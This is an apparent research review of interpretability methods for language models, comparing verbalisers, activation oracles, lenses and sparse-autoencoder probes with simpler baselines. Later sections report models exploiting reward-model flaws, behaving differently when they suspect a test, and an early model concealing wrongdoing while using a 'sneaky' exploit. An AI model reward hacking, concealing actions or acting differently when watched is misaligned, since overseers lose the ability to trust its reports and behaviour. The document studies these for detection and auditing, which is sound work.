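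The researchers also ran the reverse test, teaching invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target model. A verbaliser that only translated activations should have scored zero, but this one got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck could explain the lowest score, but it is less likely to explain the 45% on favourite foods.

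The zeros in the table are harder to interpret, because a model can recall a fact about a person without storing it in a readable form in the activations for that person's name. On a larger set of invented people, even a probe trained on the activations got only 18–38% right. If a fact isn't in the activations, failing to report it isn't the verbaliser's error, but making up an answer is.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled facts and got a more encouraging result. The input contained only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", so the oracle could not find her favourite food in the text. For the open models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. This suggests that oracles can recover some privileged information, but only a small part of what the target models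 knew. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

A later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved false, and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for them. Many apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing the nearby text.

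Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this with different training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. This change improved the oracle more than any other they made. They also found that part of the earlier poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to assign "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right, and it scored 0.83 by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

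Memory also complicates Anthropic's audit of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its rating system. That model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behaviour without searching those documents, so DeepMind's objection to the earlier audit doesn't apply. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the study. It may have been drawing on its own weights when it named the study in a description.

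Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one sign that the descriptions depended on the activations. A verbaliser trained on a later layer didn't bring up reward models, although it often mentioned particular biases. If the descriptions came from memory alone, the choice of layer should make little difference. An auditor may not care which explanation is right, since either would reveal what the model had learned, but the answer matters to anyone who claims the model was thinking about the study when it suggested chocolate.

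### How often verbalisers make things up

Researchers can count the invented claims in an explanation only where they know the truth, which usually means claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract such claims from the verbaliser's descriptions and check them. The verbaliser made false claims at a "substantial" rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

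The descriptions' claims about themes were right more often than their claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description gave the correct theme but cited a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

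These patterns may not hold for claims about what a model believes or intends. The activations contain a lot of information about the text, which limits how wrong a description of the text can be. Nobody has a comparable set of true and false claims about a model's beliefs, so nobody knows whether repeated claims about beliefs are also more likely to be true.

A verbaliser that is given a question can also base a false answer on the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into activation oracles, simple changes of wording shifted some scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on how to get past electronic locks, gave an irrelevant account of why people choose memorable brand names.

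Bauer and colleagues scored their oracles on whether they invented specific details about a model's reasoning. The score, where higher means less invention, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They point out that such a measure unfairly favors vague oracles, because an answer with no details can't contain a false one.

The researchers reduced made-up answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the test with secret words, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. The filter kept answers to only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right. For every 100 questions, it would keep about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and discard about 28 correct answers. Agreement is less reassuring when nobody knows the secret, because an oracle with a strong bias will give the same wrong answer every time.

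### A simpler reader with less room to invent

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is much simpler than a verbaliser. It uses a single linear map at each layer to read out concepts as words, and has no world knowledge or conversational habits that could influence its output.

The map comes from derivatives. If $x$ is an activation and $y$ is a vector that the model computes from it later, the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each entry of $y$ changes with each entry of $x$. The lens averages this table over a large number of token positions:

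$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},\qquad \bar J=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}J^{(n)} .$$

Multiplying an activation by $\bar J$ gives a rough estimate of what the activation contributes to the later computation, whereas an ordinary probe can pick up information that has no later effect.

Averaging makes the lens sensitive to noise. If one entry of the table is 1 at nine positions and 91 at a tenth, the average is 10, which is wrong for all ten. Anthropic found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives and the lens sometimes reads out spurious words.

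In October 2026, Anthropic presented a revised version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also computes the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words afterwards. Anthropic says it more reliably finds the intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning, but asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

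Researchers need some idea of the right answer to decide which readouts are poor. For example, they expect to see "Texas" when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If they tune a lens on questions like this, they need to test it on others, because it may only have become better at producing expected words. Filtering out poor readouts could also remove a word that looks out of place but reflects something the model computed.

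Researchers can check a readout by changing the activation it came from. If the lens shows "Texas", replacing that part of the activation with the part for "California" should change the model's answer to "Sacramento", as it did when Anthropic swapped the corresponding features. A readout that predicts such changes on new questions deserves more trust than one that only looks sensible. A linear lens could still miss concepts that the model stores in a more complicated way, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model's activation.

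### What could confirm a sentence about an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used interventions to test their verbaliser's descriptions. They repeated the experiment with the rhyme for "grab it" on Claude Opus 4.6, and the verbaliser's description mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two, it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

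The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the setting through Anthropic's public interface.

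Neither experiment fully tests the original description. Even if the verbaliser were wrong and Opus had no plan to write "rabbit", the difference between the two reconstructed activations would still point from rabbits towards mice, and adding it could still produce "mouse". A more informative test would remove only what the description claims is there, as Anthropic did when it subtracted "rabbit" in its earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

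Evidence from outside the model can provide better confirmation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples in the training data. The verbaliser could hardly have produced that evidence, and the search might have found nothing. The examples support the explanation of where the behaviour came from, but they don't confirm every sentence in the descriptions.

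When a description attributes a belief to the model, there may be no record to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the circumstances and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They examined descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of them indicated it. The model met this criterion in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

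A verbaliser that had only worked out the prompt's text could produce the same pattern, because exam questions are recognisable from their wording. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed accordingly. The prompts stayed the same in this experiment, but steering adds a test-related direction to the activations that the verbaliser describes. The result shows that the verbaliser can detect that direction when researchers add it, but it is weaker evidence about what an unsteered model believes.

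The method also missed suspicions that Opus had stated outright. In a test that gave Opus an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than Opus expressed it in writing. The researchers think this happened because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test. They consider the measure useful for comparing situations, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

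A text-only comparison, like the one Li and colleagues used, would help show whether a verbaliser is reading the activations or guessing from the text. Researchers could give the same transcript to a model without access to the activations, then have both models predict what an intervention will do. Li and colleagues suggest concentrating on inputs that the verbaliser and the target model would answer differently. If the verbaliser correctly predicted the target's behaviour on those inputs and the text-only model didn't, the extra information would most likely have come from the activations.

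## Whether explanations outperform simpler methods in practice

A verbaliser would be useful as well as informative if it predicted a model's behaviour better than a reader of the text could. DeepMind's pragmatists prefer to judge explanations by their usefulness, which also requires comparing them with simpler methods. Suppose a team explains how a model represents fraud, builds a detector from the explanation and catches 95% of fraudulent emails. If a plain probe trained on the same emails also catches 95%, the detector's success is not evidence for the explanation.

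Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If $E$ is the claim that the explanation is correct and $S$ is success at the task, then

$$\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(\text{not }E\mid S)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(S\mid \text{not }E)} .$$

If a correct explanation would succeed at a task 95% of the time and a wrong one 90%, success multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by only 1.06. The multiplier rises to 9.5 if a wrong explanation would succeed 10% of the time. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a simple baseline gives a rough idea of how often a wrong explanation would succeed. If a probe can do the task without any explanation, a wrong explanation probably can too.

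### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of this kind. The task was to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model complied. They expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every entry of an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should have fewer of these differences available to it.

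They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for its word count. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new disguises, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

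Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set.

The SAE did help reveal a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. Smith and colleagues removed differences like this before they compared the methods, which also helped the plain probe. They think they might have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

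### SAE probes on 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The standard methods included logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

The researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on that data would have made SAEs look better than they are. They picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and then measured it on the test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding an option can lower the test score under this procedure. If an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and logistic regression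 scores 0.91, the procedure picks the SAE probe, even if their test scores turn out to be 0.88 and 0.90.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Validation scores were unreliable when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage with wrong labels and often did worse when the test data differed.

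The researchers also showed how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, but the baselines were still limited to the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

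Simpler methods could also have led to some of the apparent discoveries made with SAEs. One SAE feature was good at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe also pointed to punctuation when researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it was most active.

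SAEs did better on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it often didn't match the labels. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which was trained on labels with the same faults. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, and the researchers could also use logistic regression to find mislabelled examples.

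### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had at least one feature that supposedly stood for it. The other methods learned from up to 144 example texts per concept. Another language model could write all the examples for one concept for less than a cent.

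To measure steering, they gave the models ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. These are the averages over both models and all the layers tested:

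| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

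The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six responses failed completely on one of the three ratings. The prompting baseline, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, worked far better. An SAE feature might still represent the concept in its description, but the steering results are not evidence that it does.

The detection results suggest that many of the descriptions were inaccurate. Using examples instead of descriptions to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often had a suitable feature, but not the one whose description matched the concept. Even 0.917 is barely better than the score from counting words. The linear probe was among the best methods at recognising a concept but among the worst at producing one, so a high detection score doesn't show that a method can produce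 the concept.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) found that the poor steering result does not hold for all SAE features. It used SAEs from the same public collection but labelled the features differently. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, people tag posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. A random sample of features with their published descriptions did about as badly as before.

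Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAE features with LoRA's published AxBench score, but the two were tested on different concepts. In AxBench, the researchers chose the concepts first and then looked for a way to steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which the SAE had the best features, which is an easier test. Prompting also did better on their simpler concepts than it had in AxBench. LoRA might have improved as well, but they did not run it on the new concepts.

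They say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so tuning probably doesn't account for the improvement. The choice of feature seems to matter more. The features that the new procedure selected were better for steering than random ones, even with their original descriptions. Some SAE features therefore have the effects one would expect from a good label, although prompting is still the better way to simply get a model to write about a topic such as baseball.

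### Steering a model that suspects a test

Prompting is less obviously competitive when the problem is that the model suspects the prompt, as in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that DeepMind's team used as its main example. The model was given 100 invented scenarios in which it had a chance to misbehave. It never did, and in more than 80% of its responses it said it suspected a test.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the final model with an earlier version from its training. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts.

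Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some directions also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Most had an effect of 5% or less, and several had none. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of tests less and led to no misaligned actions, so damage to the model probably doesn't explain the main result. The control is a better comparison for the SAE features than for the prompt pairs, whose vectors had different lengths.

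The SAE was mainly useful for showing that something had changed during training. Once researchers suspected test awareness, the prompt pairs were enough to investigate it, and as DeepMind's team noted, no SAE feature did better. The random features control for damage, but they don't show how a simpler method would compare. One simpler method would be to rewrite the scenarios until the model no longer detected a test. Steering would still have an advantage when researchers couldn't make a scenario convincing enough.

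The experiment is weaker evidence about what normally keeps the model from misbehaving. Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from the earlier version, without steering. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The effect of steering also depended on the scenario, with misaligned actions in a few percent of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and in none about financial crime.

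Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, responded differently. When Anthropic steered it in a similar way, it mentioned tests less often but hardly misbehaved more, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Opus, unlike Sonnet, had not been trained on scenarios much like the tests, so Hua guesses that it relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. Alternatively, the steering may have made Opus talk less about tests without removing its suspicion that it was being tested.

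### Internal evidence about unwanted actions

Anthropic now also uses activations to investigate past misbehaviour by its models, which Lindsey gave as one reason for the team's new priorities. In its notes on Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* describes two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. SAE features for concealment, backdoors and strategic manipulation were active at the time. In one episode, features labelled "rootkit/backdoor" and "malware/trojan trigger mechanisms" were active as the model found and used an exploit that it called "sneaky".

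These readings are consistent with the model knowing it was doing something underhand, but the features may instead reflect the subject of the work, since a model that repairs a backdoor also has to represent backdoors. One control is to measure the same features in sessions where a model does legitimate security work. Another is to have a person or model judge the intention from the transcript alone. In this case the word "sneaky" would have given that reader a good clue, so the features may have added little.

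Internal evidence adds more when nobody knows which transcripts to read. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during the model's training and tracked features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. A fair test of this system would give a language model the same transcripts and computing budget, then count the real problems each found and the false alarms each raised.

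The investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian has better support, because investigators found faulty examples in the training data. However, someone who hadn't looked at any activations might also have searched the data for English prompts with Russian responses. The faulty examples are therefore good evidence for the diagnosis but weaker evidence that the verbaliser was necessary.

### Useful but false, true but useless

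The question marks in DeepMind's early data show how a tool can work for a different reason than its users think. A detector that treated every question as harmless would have scored well on those data, and its developers could have believed that it recognised harmful intent. It would have been useful as long as harmful requests were phrased as instructions, but it would have missed any phrased as questions.

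An accurate explanation can also be useless for a given task. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. "Responds to 'living room' in English" may be an accurate explanation of the feature, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect the phrase in French.

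Marks, who led the auditing game with the hidden aim, objects more generally to treating these failures as evidence against SAEs. He expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from how well SAEs find those concepts. If he is right, a perfect SAE and a poor one would both probably have lost to the plain probe, so the loss is only weak evidence about which kind we have.

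In their exchange, a member of DeepMind's team replied that harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if a probe can find it and they can't, whether the SAEs are badly trained or the model has no such concept. This is a good reason to use the probe, but it doesn't tell us which explanation is right. Better training could fix badly trained SAEs. If the model has no such concept, though, the SAEs would be describing it correctly, and the mistake would be to expect the model to share our concepts.

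### Tasks that would reward a correct explanation

A plain probe is hard to outperform when researchers have good labelled examples of what they want to detect. Marks therefore looks for problems where such examples are hard to get. For example, a model might tell people what it believes to be true, or what it thinks they believe. If the people who label its answers are right about every question in the data, both habits produce the same answers, and no probe can learn the difference from the labels. An explanation that identified which habit the model has would predict what it says to someone who is mistaken.

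Marks gives a real example of the same approach, in which researchers used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. The task had seemed to require looking inside the model, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks still thinks using SAE features could work on harder problems of this kind, though he is less confident than he was.

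Testing predictions also makes it less likely that an explanation succeeds by luck. A commenter in the same discussion suggests using SAEs to predict what a model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. This would be a fairer test of an SAE than whether it reproduces a human definition of harm, since whether the model refuses depends on the concepts the model itself uses. A plain probe can also learn to predict refusals, so the informative cases are new conditions in which the explanation and the probe give different predictions.

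The French sentences were a test of this sort. If the "living room" feature stood for the idea of a living room in any language, it should have scored high in French, but it did not. The comparison between the two Claude models could have been another test. If awareness of tests restrains Claude models in general, steering should have made Opus 4.5 misbehave more, whereas it should have made little difference if the practice scenarios in Sonnet's training were responsible. The result fits the second explanation, but Hua proposed it after seeing the result, when it was easy to find one that fitted. The same result would have been much stronger evidence if he had written the explanation down beforehand.

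Suppose researchers prepare 50 new requests, and a model's past behaviour suggests that it will refuse them all. The researchers use their explanation of its refusals to pick ten that they predict it will answer. If it answers nine of those and one of the other 40, the result is almost certainly not luck, because a random choice of ten would do that well about once in 26 million attempts. But the researchers might have been able to pick the same ten just by reading the requests, without the explanation. To check, they could ask people who know the model well but have not seen the explanation to pick ten requests before anyone runs the test.
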